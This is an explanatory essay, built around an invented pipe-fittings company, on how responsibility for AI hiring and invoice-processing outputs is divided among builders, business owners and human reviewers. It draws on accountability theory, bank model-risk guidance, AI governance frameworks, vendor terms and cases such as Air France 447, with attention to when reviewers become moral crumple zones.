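# Who is responsible for an AI system's outputs at work, and when it is unfair to put that responsibility on reviewers

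## The people behind an AI output, and what it means to call them responsible

Being responsible for an AI output at work means having to explain, pay or take the blame when an organisation acts on the output and it turns out to be wrong. The issue arises wherever companies use AI systems to rank job applicants, code invoices, score loan applications or sort insurance claims. No one person produces these outputs. Engineers build the system, a manager decides to use it, and employees act on its results. Often another employee has the job of checking outputs before or after they take effect. This is a form of human oversight (commonly called "human in the loop"), in which a person monitors an AI system and can intervene.

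Ordinary staff, such as HR officers for applicants and accountants for invoices, usually do the checking. Critics argue that organisations are burdening these people with responsibility for systems they do not understand and cannot change. Whether the critics are right depends partly on facts about the work and partly on what "responsible" means, since the word covers several different relations between a person and a bad result.

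Calder Fittings is an invented company that makes pipe fittings and employs 1,200 people. It uses one AI tool to rank job applicants, and HR officers check the rankings. It uses another to code invoices (assign each charge to an account in the books) and approve them for payment. Accountants check the invoices the tool does not approve.

### From a CV to a rejection

A data supplier gathered old applications and hiring decisions from other employers and chose which to include in the ranking tool's training data. A vendor trained a ranking model on those records and paired it with a parser, a program that turns a CV into fields such as job titles and dates. The vendor's engineers decided what counts as a strong application. Calder's in-house data scientist connected the tool to the company's job portal and tested it. The engineers and the data scientist are the builders, meaning anyone who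 designs, trains, tests or configures the system.

The head of recruitment is the business owner, the manager who decides that Calder will use the tool, for which vacancies and on what terms. He set the cut-off so that the top 15% of applicants go forward. Hiring managers are business users, who act on the tool's outputs in their ordinary work, here by interviewing the people on the shortlist. The reviewer is an HR officer who checks a sample of rejections each week and can put a candidate back. The HR director, who is in senior management, decides company policy on AI in hiring and how many hours the HR officers get for checking. The applicant decides only whether to apply and whether to complain afterwards.

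In May a woman with nine years' experience applies for a job as a production planner. Her CV shows an eighteen-month break, during which she looked after her father. In March an engineer at the vendor changed the parser to record such breaks in a separate field instead of folding them into the neighbouring jobs. The new version is more accurate, but the ranking model gives weight to unbroken employment, and the change drops her application just below the cut-off. She gets a rejection by email that evening. Her application is not in the HR officer's sample. The data scientist noticed in April that people with career breaks were disappearing from shortlists, and asked the head of recruitment to widen the cut-off until the vendor could look into it. The head of recruitment didn't change it because three vacancies were overdue.

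The story is invented, but the mechanism is real. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe hiring systems assembled from different suppliers' parsers, ranking algorithms and thresholds. They point out that a parser can be free of bias on its own yet contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. Vendors design the algorithms but cannot see how each employer uses them, while employers choose the vendor and the settings but cannot inspect the algorithms. Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their evidence is a literature review and a reading of three sets of regulations, so it is better suited to explaining how such failures happen than to estimating how often they do.

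### From an invoice to a payment

The invoice tool involves a similar set of people. The vendor trained its model on public collections of invoices. Calder's data scientist added five years of the company's own invoices, with the account codes Calder's accountants had assigned, so the accountants' past habits and mistakes are part of the training data. The financial controller is the business owner. The staff who release payments are business users, and the accountants who check doubtful invoices are the reviewers.

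Someone decides how doubtful an invoice must be before a person checks it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, show one way to make that decision. A model reads each field on the page, such as the amount or the date, and a separate scoring layer estimates the probability *p* that the reading is correct. The system accepts the field if *p* ≥ λ and otherwise sends it to a person. The builders calibrate the threshold λ on held-back documents so that the share of errors among accepted fields stays at or below α, a limit that the organisation running the system chooses. On three public sets of documents, with α at 10%, the method approved 49–72% of fields without human review. When the researchers relied on the model's own confidence signals instead, only 0.1–7.0% of fields could be approved under the same limit.

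At Calder, the financial controller picks α. If she picks 2%, up to 200 of 10,000 fields that the tool approves can be wrong while the tool still meets its specification. The accountants will see none of those 200, because only the fields that fail the gate reach their screens. Accountants also differ in how they treat the doubtful fields. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept outputs that the system had marked as uncertain.

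A tool can also read every field correctly and still approve an invoice it should have held. *TRACE* (2026) describes an illustrative case in which an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using other software, handles a $45,000 consulting invoice. Company policy requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000, but the written procedure the agent follows still has an old limit of $50,000. A database query returns a flag showing that this supplier needs procurement review, but the procedure does not mention the flag and the agent does not act on it.

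Suppose the same invoice goes through Calder. The person who forgot to update the procedure works in finance and is neither a builder nor a reviewer. The company pays, and an auditor objects two months later. Calder freezes the supplier's next invoices while it investigates, so the supplier has to wait for its money even though its bill was honest.

People at the end of these chains often cannot see what others did further up. Each organisation can add its own system prompt, a standing set of instructions to a language model, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that deployers and users will often not know what the others added. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that suppliers may keep knowledge of a risk to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), in discussing what scholars call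 the problem of many hands, notes that each party may take responsibility only for the component it directly controls.

### Five senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible for the planner's rejection depends on what "responsible" means. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) uses the example of a guest who knocks over a vase at a party. The guest is responsible in the sense of having caused the breakage. But a host who comes in from the kitchen and demands to know who is responsible wants to know whose fault it is, and perhaps who will pay.

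Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (causal, role, legal and moral) and set out what each one requires. They treat having to justify oneself as part of moral responsibility. In a workplace it should count as a separate sense, because people often have to explain things that nobody blames them for. That makes five senses, and at Calder a different person is responsible in each.

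| Sense | What it requires | Who, in the planner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused it | Being one of the causes, not necessarily the main one | The vendor's engineer |
| Holding a role with duties | A task or duty that comes with one's position | The HR officer |
| Being morally to blame | Causing it by choice, being able to foresee it, and falling short of a moral standard | The head of recruitment |
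| Having to answer for it | A duty to explain oneself to someone who can judge and impose consequences | The HR director |
| Being legally liable | A legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty | Calder Fittings itself |

The engineer caused the rejection but is not to blame for it. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Her update is a cause in this sense, because without it the application would have cleared the cut-off. The cut-off is also a cause, and so is the head of recruitment, since many things can cause the same result in this sense. The engineer is not to blame because she could not reasonably have foreseen how her parser would combine with Calder's settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* makes the same point with the example of a person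 who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

The head of recruitment is in a worse position. He could have moved the cut-off, he knew from the data scientist what would happen if he left it, and he owed applicants more care than that. He might point to the overdue vacancies as an excuse, and since blame comes in degrees, that might lessen his.

The HR officer is responsible in the sense of having a job to do, and she did it as instructed. Porter and colleagues propose that such a duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. "Check rejections" is not clear until someone states how many to check and against what. She is also the person the applicant is most likely to reach by telephone, so she could become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple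 zone, someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

The HR director joined Calder in June, after the rejection, so she did not cause it, but she still has to account for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for something they did not cause. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the view that nobody can be accountable for something without also being responsible for it. He contrasts this with Helen Nissenbaum's position that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did. Ordinary management practice looks much closer to Nissenbaum's position.

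Calder is a person only in law, and it is liable only if the rejection counts as unlawful discrimination. Employers can be liable for wrongs their employees commit, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility does not require having helped cause the wrong.

The table has no row for the tool. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from both moral and legal responsibility, arguing that no legal system treats them as persons and that they cannot choose to act differently. If Calder tells the applicant that the algorithm rejected her, it has named a cause but has not answered the other four questions.

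### Having to answer, and to whom

The HR director's position, accountability, is the one that organisations can most easily create. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard definition, which is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition applies easily to the HR director, whose forum might be the board, a court or a regulator.

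Each part of the definition excludes something that is often mistaken for accountability. If Calder publishes a web page about its responsible use of AI, it has been transparent, but no particular forum can question it. If the director briefs the board and the board can do nothing about what it hears, she has only supplied information. This is why Bovens insists that consequences be possible, though they need not be formal and the forum need not impose any. Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct, so consulting the HR officers before buying the tool would be a good idea but would count as participation.

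Different forums apply different standards. A board may ask how much the failure cost, while a court may ask whether it was lawful. Lechterman therefore holds that an accountability relationship needs agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standard. A line in the HR officer's job description that makes her "accountable for AI-assisted rejections" specifies who owes the account and roughly for what, but not whether she answers to the head of recruitment for the speed of hiring or to the applicants for its fairness. She could meet one of these standards and fail the other.

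### Control and authority

We also need to know whether the person who must answer for an output could have done anything about it. That depends on control, which Grote, Parker and Crowston define in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* as understanding what is happening in a situation and being able to influence it in predictable ways. A person needs both. The HR officer can put a candidate back on the list, but she sees a rank and no reasons, so she cannot tell which candidates need it. The data scientist has worked out the pattern but is not allowed to change the cut-off. The vendor's engineer can rewrite the parser but has never seen a Calder shortlist.

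Grote and colleagues acknowledge that in management, "control" can also mean constraining what other people do through rules, targets and supervision. Accountability is one form of this control. A company that requires an HR officer to sign off each batch of rejections can therefore truthfully report that it has controls in place, even if nobody involved has control over which applicants the tool rejects.

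Authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision. The HR officer has authority over individual rejections but, without understanding the tool, can only overrule it at random. The data scientist could predict quite accurately how a 20% cut-off would change the shortlists, but has no right to set one.

Grote and colleagues argue that risks grow when the people held accountable for an outcome are not the people who control it. Those held accountable want to prevent harm but lack the means, and those in control have less reason to prevent it. Someone with control can also create both problems at once by passing accountability to someone without control. The theory's propositions still need testing, and there is little direct evidence for them. Grote and colleagues note that researchers who study accountability seldom examine whether the people held to account had enough control.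 They cite only a few studies that examine this, including one in which autonomy at work reduced the stress of being accountable.

They also allow a more hopeful reading. If the system is fairly simple, builders can provide explanations and a way to correct errors, and managers can give reviewers time to use them and avoid punishing those who override the tool. Accountability is then useful because it gives people a reason to use the control they have.

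Calder could immediately make the HR officer answerable for every rejection, and give her authority to reverse them, by writing her name on a form. But to understand the ranking model and influence how it ranks next week's applicants, she would need documents from the vendor, access to the settings, training and many paid hours. The next question is whether Calder can fairly hold her answerable without providing these and, if not, who should be answerable instead.

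## How organisations divide responsibility among builders, owners and users

Suppose Calder's data scientist had never noticed that people with career breaks were being left off shortlists, and so hadn't warned the head of recruitment. The vendor's engineer would have been as blameless as before. The head of recruitment would have kept an ordinary cut-off for ordinary reasons, and the HR officer would have checked her sample as instructed. The production planner would still have been rejected, and it would be hard to find anyone at fault.

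The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government policy, each in a limited way, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top. At Calder that would be the HR director, even though she arrived after the rejection. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, which treats a manager who ignored a warning the same as one who never received it. Thompson thought both answers too crude and preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether their act or omission contributed to the result and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

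In the version without a warning, ignorance seems to excuse everyone, but it is a much weaker excuse for someone who had a duty to find out. If Calder had made it somebody's job to test each parser update on recent applications, and that person had skipped the test, their ignorance would itself be a failure to do the job. This is a major reason to divide responsibility in advance.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She listed three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. With machine learning, Grote and colleagues point out, people also reshape systems by using them, which blurs the line between what builders and users should each control. They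 give Google's image-recognition system, which classified Black people as gorillas, as an example of builders losing control. Google reportedly responded by blocking the category, and it remained unclear whether its developers could not find a fuller solution or lacked the resources to look for one.

### Writing down who does what

The simplest formal tool is a responsibility matrix, which managers often call a RACI chart. It lists tasks down one side and people along the top. R, for "responsible", marks the person who does the task, A the person who answers for it, C anyone to consult beforehand and I anyone to inform. The usual rule is that each task has exactly one A. This meaning of "responsible" is narrower than any of the five senses in the planner's case. A matrix for Calder's ranking tool might look like this.

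| Task | Data scientist | Head of recruitment | HR officer | HR director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool before launch | R | A | C | I |
| Set the cut-off | C | R and A | C | I |
| Check a weekly sample of rejections | I | A | R | I |
| Test each vendor update on recent applications | R | A | I | I |

Calder never wrote down anything like the last row. Doing so would have required the data scientist to run the March parser on old applications, and the head of recruitment to answer for what he did with the results. The third row matters for the HR officer because she does the checking, but the head of recruitment answers for whether it is adequate. If the sample is too small to reveal a pattern, he is responsible.

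The vendor's engineer has no column in the matrix because Calder cannot assign her work and can reach her only through its contract with the vendor. A matrix also lists only the tasks somebody thought of, and failures caused by the problem of many hands tend to arise between those tasks. An organisation can also put an R under someone's name without giving them the hours or skills the task needs.

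Companies often use coarser divisions. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Nathan Olson of the consultancy Baker Tilly makes the business owner accountable for outputs and their review, while IT handles safe use, data protection and cybersecurity, and legal and risk teams handle regulatory compliance. Olson does not mention the tool's error rate. If it counts as part of "outputs", the business owner is accountable for it but usually cannot change it.

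### Independent checks and the rules for bank models

A matrix shows who does each task, but the people in it may all want the same thing. At Calder, everyone who could have widened the cut-off also wanted the vacancies filled. The three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes, deals with this by separating those who take risks from those who check them. The first line delivers the product or service and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, reports independently on whether the other two are working.

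Banks apply a version of this to their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, became the standard reference, and a paper from Microsoft describes it in terms of three lines of defence. The text published by the FDIC (2024), another American bank regulator, divides the roles into ownership, controls and compliance. For a model that scores loan applications, the owner might be the head of lending, who has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. She must make sure that developers build the model properly, somebody validates it and staff use it as intended. Control staff manage the independent validation and have the authority to restrict the model's use. Internal audit checks that the validation happened and that the owner and control staff followed the rules. Above them all, the board is ultimately responsible,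 though it generally delegates the work to senior management.

Under this guidance, a data scientist has to document and test the model, then accept criticism from people who did not build it. The regulators call this criticism "effective challenge". In its current form, it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. An HR officer who checks rejections at Calder has none of these for the ranking tool. Her check may be useful, but it is part of the first line, and Calder would be mistaken to count it as independent oversight of the model.

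In the 2011 guidance, the loan officer is the nearest thing to a reviewer and appears chiefly as someone who sometimes overrides the model. Banks should record these overrides and study the reasons for them. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. A reviewer's disagreement is therefore evidence about the builders' work, and it goes back to people who can act on it. Under the same guidance, vendors should supply test results for the models they sell to banks and state the models' limitations, but the bank must still validate its own use.

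The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the FDIC and a third regulator, keeps effective challenge and asks for "clear roles and responsibilities with well-defined accountability". But its section on roles no longer describes a model owner, and its section on monitoring no longer tells banks to analyse overrides. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators regard them as new and rapidly changing. If a bank replaces its loan-scoring model with a language model, the guidance therefore no longer applies, and the bank must decide for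 itself who owns the system and who may stop it.

### Frameworks written for AI

Two widely used frameworks cover AI of every kind, though in less detail. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the American standards agency, recommends that organisations document who does what and define the roles of the people who oversee AI systems, and that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. IT Brew notes that the framework spreads responsibility across "AI actors", including developers, vendors, data evaluators and end users. This fairly describes how AI systems come about, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much responsibility each actor has.

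ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. Top management must assign roles and the authority to carry them out. The standard also covers how a company divides responsibilities with its suppliers and customers, and it calls for a way for staff to report concerns. A reporting channel would have helped Calder's data scientist, whose warning went only to the manager with overdue vacancies. Reviewers can also use the channel to complain, but the standard does not set how much time they get or how many outputs they must check.

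Singapore's framework is more specific. The country's digital ministry launched it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The regulator, IMDA, revised the framework after comments from more than 60 companies. The revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how to divide duties among four groups.

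Leaders decide which uses to permit and what data an agent may reach. Product teams, which include the AI engineers, design the agent, test it before release, monitor it afterwards and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break the system. Users must attend training, follow the usage policies and report problems promptly. IMDA also gives the organisation duties towards reviewers, though they are not a separate group. The organisation should keep approval requests short and clear about the risk, ensure reviewers have the expertise to judge what they approve, and regularly audit whether their oversight still works.

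The framework includes an example of such a division from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, whose Singapore office built an application that drafts research sections for internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the application suits its purpose and remains accountable for its responsible use, including appropriate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The builders, whom PwC calls its AI Factory, choose the model and write the prompts. They also monitor the underlying model for changes and handle updates so that users don't have to. Employees who use the drafts check them for accuracy, completeness and consistency with established methods.

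At Calder, nobody had the AI Factory's job of watching for model changes, and the parser update reached the shortlists unchecked. PwC's reviewers also have an easier task than Calder's, because they are subject specialists reading a draft they can correct directly. An HR officer who sees a rank without reasons has nothing comparable to correct. PwC's example, which it wrote itself, describes who has which duty but doesn't report how many errors the reviewers catch.

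Another of IMDA's examples is closer to the planner's case. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, keeps human approval at the shortlisting and final selection stages and shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking. It also trains them to recognise where its agents may go wrong, including by misinterpreting a non-standard career path. The training is sensible, and Calder's HR officer would have benefited from it. But it also makes the recruiter partly responsible for handling a weakness that the builders already know about. If she then misses an unusual career path, it becomes easier to say that she should have caught it.

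IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything automatically, while the American bank regulators' 2011 guidance treats a high rate as a sign of a faulty model. Both can be right, because the rate depends on both the reviewer and the model. Suppose one in 100 of the invoice codes that Calder's accountants check is wrong. An accountant who finds every error approves 99 out of 100, and so does one who rejects one code at random from every 100. To tell them apart, Calder has to check whether the overrides were right, as the 2011 guidance recommended.

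### What developers' terms pass to customers

All these frameworks tell an organisation to clarify duties with its suppliers, but a small company usually accepts the supplier's standard terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals require users to evaluate outputs for accuracy and suitability for their purpose before using or sharing them, "including using human review as appropriate". The terms also forbid using an output about a person to make decisions with legal or material consequences for that person, such as employment or credit decisions. An HR officer who pasted a rejected applicant's CV into a personal ChatGPT account for a second opinion, and acted on the answer, would probably be breaking these terms.

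OpenAI's terms for business customers make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy and appropriateness, again with human review "as appropriate". Neither clause specifies how many outputs to check or what the checker should know. A company could conclude that it complies whether an expert studies each case or a junior employee glances at one in fifty.

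OpenAI does accept some responsibility. Its *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity (a promise to cover certain claims) to API customers, who connect their own software to its models, when a third party alleges that an output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity has exceptions, and it does not help a company facing a complaint from a wrongly rejected applicant, because that complaint is not about intellectual property.

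A reasonable argument for terms like these is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to write advertising slogans or to sort loan applications, and only the customer can say how accurate the output has to be. This is a good argument for making customers responsible for whether an output is appropriate, but a weaker one for making them responsible for whether it is accurate. The developer can test a model on thousands of cases and learn how often it fails and on what, while a reviewer sees one output at a time and may not have the correct answer to compare it with.

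If Calder's vendor had built its ranking tool on an OpenAI model, the vendor, as OpenAI's customer, would have the duty to evaluate outputs. It could pass that duty to Calder through a similar clause in their contract, and Calder could pass it to the HR officer through the job description. The ability to change the model would stay with OpenAI. Contracts do not settle everything, since a rejected applicant's rights depend on the legal duties of providers and deployers, but the job description is often the only one of these documents that the reviewer has read.

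### Who owns AI inside companies

In *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), the compliance firm Schellman reports that 42% of the organisations it surveyed leave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. Another 16% leave them to a chief data or AI officer, and 10% to the chief executive. Mitchell (2026), in *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure*, gives the sample as 525 US professionals involved in AI governance. Only 44% of respondents said their organisation had procedures for responding to AI incidents.

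Schellman sells AI governance services, so it benefits if companies conclude that their governance is inadequate. The poll question was about purchasing, which is only part of ownership. Schellman adds that in most of these organisations the executive who decides on a tool is also held accountable if it fails, but its article gives no figure for this. The poll does suggest that the formal owner is often someone in technology. At Calder, that would be a person who signed the contract and has never seen a shortlist. The head of recruitment, who chose the cut-off, might not appear in the governance documents.

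ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs and found uncertainty over who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which 45% of board members, but only 22% of top executives, put clear executive ownership among the three most important factors in being ready to use AI. Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey report, said top executives worry less about ownership because so many people in a company are involved in AI, though Thompson would have seen the number of people involved as a reason for concern.

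In August, Fortune (2026) described a later Pearl Meyer poll of 116 directors, executives and senior managers. The managers below the top executives, who are probably the most closely involved in introducing AI, were the least convinced that anyone clearly owned the decisions and their results. The sample is small and included no reviewers, but an accountant or HR officer is unlikely to have a clearer picture than the senior managers above them.

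### How builders see their own share

Builders often place responsibility on others in the supply chain. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not think the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power or ability to answer them. One reason was modularity, in which engineers build a component that others will combine with many more, so harm seems to depend on whoever uses the component next or whoever supplied the data or model. The engineers also worked to customers' requirements, which made it natural to treat a system's use as the customer's concern.

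Stephen Slota and colleagues interviewed 26 people from AI research, law and policy for *Many Hands Make Many Fingers to Point* (2023). The interviewees said that spreading work across designers, deployers and regulators makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Users who do not understand a system are poorly placed to challenge it. Slota and colleagues concluded that accountability depends partly on building systems that people can question and adjust while using them, work that only builders can do.

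Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they do show the reasoning behind them. Some of it is sound, since no guideline could have told the engineer who changed the parser what Calder's cut-off was. The reasoning fails when the builder already knows of a weakness or could find it with an ordinary test. An engineer who knows that the ranking model favours unbroken employment can predict which applicants it will disadvantage without seeing Calder's settings.

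### Business owners or builders

If they had to choose one side, many executives would hold the business answerable for an AI system's outputs. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, accepts that a provider may share responsibility for a defect. But he argues that a company cannot give an AI agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor for what happens. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

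These executives work for companies that sell software, so it suits them to place responsibility with buyers, but their argument is still a good one. The same tool can be safe for one job and dangerous for another, and the buyer picks the job. ITPro describes a system that is good at spotting discrepancies in invoices but unsuitable for changing a supplier's bank details. Only Calder can decide which of these the tool may do. Calder also knows its applicants and suppliers better than any vendor, and it keeps the savings when the tool replaces hours of reading. If the business could keep the savings and leave the cost of errors to someone else, it would have little reason to check whether the tool was good enough.

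One argument for holding builders responsible is that the business owner's choices depend on their work. Calder's financial controller can choose a 2% error limit for the invoice tool, but the tool may exceed it if the builders calibrate the threshold badly. Builders also determine what the reviewer sees. If they design a screen that shows an HR officer a rank but no reasons, she cannot supply the missing information, however diligent she is.

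De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure the builders' share of responsibility, in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They took 1,256 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, used a language model to select those that happened at work, and matched these to a list of occupational tasks, which left 214. They separately asked 202 workers and 197 developers what they would want from an AI system doing such tasks, using twelve pairs of opposed traits, such as fast versus explainable.

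The researchers then used the language model to answer two questions about each trait from the news coverage of each incident: whether the system showed the trait that the workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the opposite trait. They counted a mismatch as a cause when the first answer was yes and the second was no, and found such a mismatch in about 83% of the incidents (179 of 214). To decide whether developers were responsible, they checked whether the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that the workers did not want. They report that this was true for 74% of the mismatched tasks, but the counts in their paper (293 of 378) come to 78%.

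In human resources, the mismatch was mostly about speed. Workers wanted systems that explained their decisions and let people challenge them, but the systems in the incidents gave fast, final answers. For example, Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed people based largely on punctuality and could not allow for traffic or bad weather.

The study gives reason to take design seriously, but it cannot show that builders are more to blame than business owners. The developers in the survey did not build the systems that failed, so the 74% compares one group of engineers' preferences with what other people's products did. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Almost any system that makes mistakes could fit that description, which may inflate the 83%. The method also has only two categories,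 developers and other causes. If a manager who wants vacancies filled quickly asks for a fast tool and engineers build it, the result counts against the engineers. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities, and quote an engineer who said that people inside Amazon considered Flex a great success.

The two cases are compatible if they are about particular decisions rather than outputs as a whole. A business owner should answer for using a tool on a given task, for the settings he chose and for ignoring a warning. Builders should answer for the error rates they report, for weaknesses they knew of or could have found by testing, and for what the reviewer can see. Under Wilczek's rule, an employee who reviews an exception is responsible only for the decision she is genuinely able to make. Calder's HR officer is therefore responsible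 only for the rejections she examined, which did not include the planner's.

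## When the person nearest the failure takes the blame

If the planner complains, Calder could truthfully announce that its human review missed a good candidate. Anyone who read that would imagine a careless HR officer and would not think to ask about the parser update, the cut-off or the warning that the head of recruitment ignored.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame while the technology appears sound. Elish calls this a misattribution of responsibility and says it can be accidental or intentional.

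### Air France 447 and the Uber test car

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a reliable airspeed reading, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly in a mode without the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. The remedy is to push the nose down, and the crew had enough time and height to do it. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

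The design of the cockpit made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct move, but the warning started again whenever a pilot did it.

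French investigators found several causes, including the frozen sensors, the feedback the system gave, and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets led their stories with the pilots. CNN explained only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish gives two reasons why the pilots were badly placed. First, the junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, and skills fade when people don't use them. Second, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the software on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so the failure could only be the pilots'. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related point about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on decades of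 research into industrial disasters. Many accidents happen while every component is working as intended, because the danger comes from how the components interact. An investigator who looks only for a broken part is likely to blame the operator.

The pilots had some control, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. She argues that their share of the public blame was larger than their share of control over what happened.

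Elish also applies the concept to self-driving cars, and one of these examples is closer to office work because it involves someone hired to watch a machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the impact, and within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

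Two months later, federal investigators reported in their preliminary findings that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. Uber's system also switched off the modified Volvo's own safety features when it was driving. With those features on, the car would probably have braked in time. The driver, who was facing a possible manslaughter charge when Elish wrote, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

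This is a harder case for the concept than Flight 447. The driver had a brake pedal and one task, and she was reportedly streaming a television programme, so it is difficult to say that she had no control. Elish questions the task instead. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then taking over in a second or two. Google had changed the direction of its self-driving project because it could not solve this problem. Even if the driver was at fault for looking away, Uber can also be at fault for relying on her not to. She is a crumple zone to the extent that blaming her stopped people from asking about Uber's decisions.

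### Why a little control can be worse than none

In each of Elish's cases, the person blamed is close to the failure, because they were operating the system or signed off on the decision, but has little control over what happens. Blaming them makes the rest of the system look as though it worked.

Someone who has the power to act can still lack control if they cannot tell what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off cooling pumps that the safety system had started, which made the accident much worse. Their control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, and the indirect reading they relied on was misleading. Calder's HR officer has the same kind of problem on a smaller scale, because the ranks she sees come without explanations.

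Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The technicians were closest to the failure, but the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already established who was at fault. The technicians also could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain.

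The pilots and the Uber driver could have intervened, at least in theory, which made it easy to say that they should have. A worker with a little control may therefore get more blame than one with none. If Calder's HR officer only forwarded the tool's rejection emails, few people would hold her responsible for them. But she can put a candidate back, so leaving one out looks like her decision, even though she cannot tell which ones she should put back.

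Elish expects crumple zones to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has traced the causes. Most office errors get no publicity, but a company can do the same thing on a small scale if it decides who is to blame within a week of a complaint and doesn't read the system's logs until a month later.

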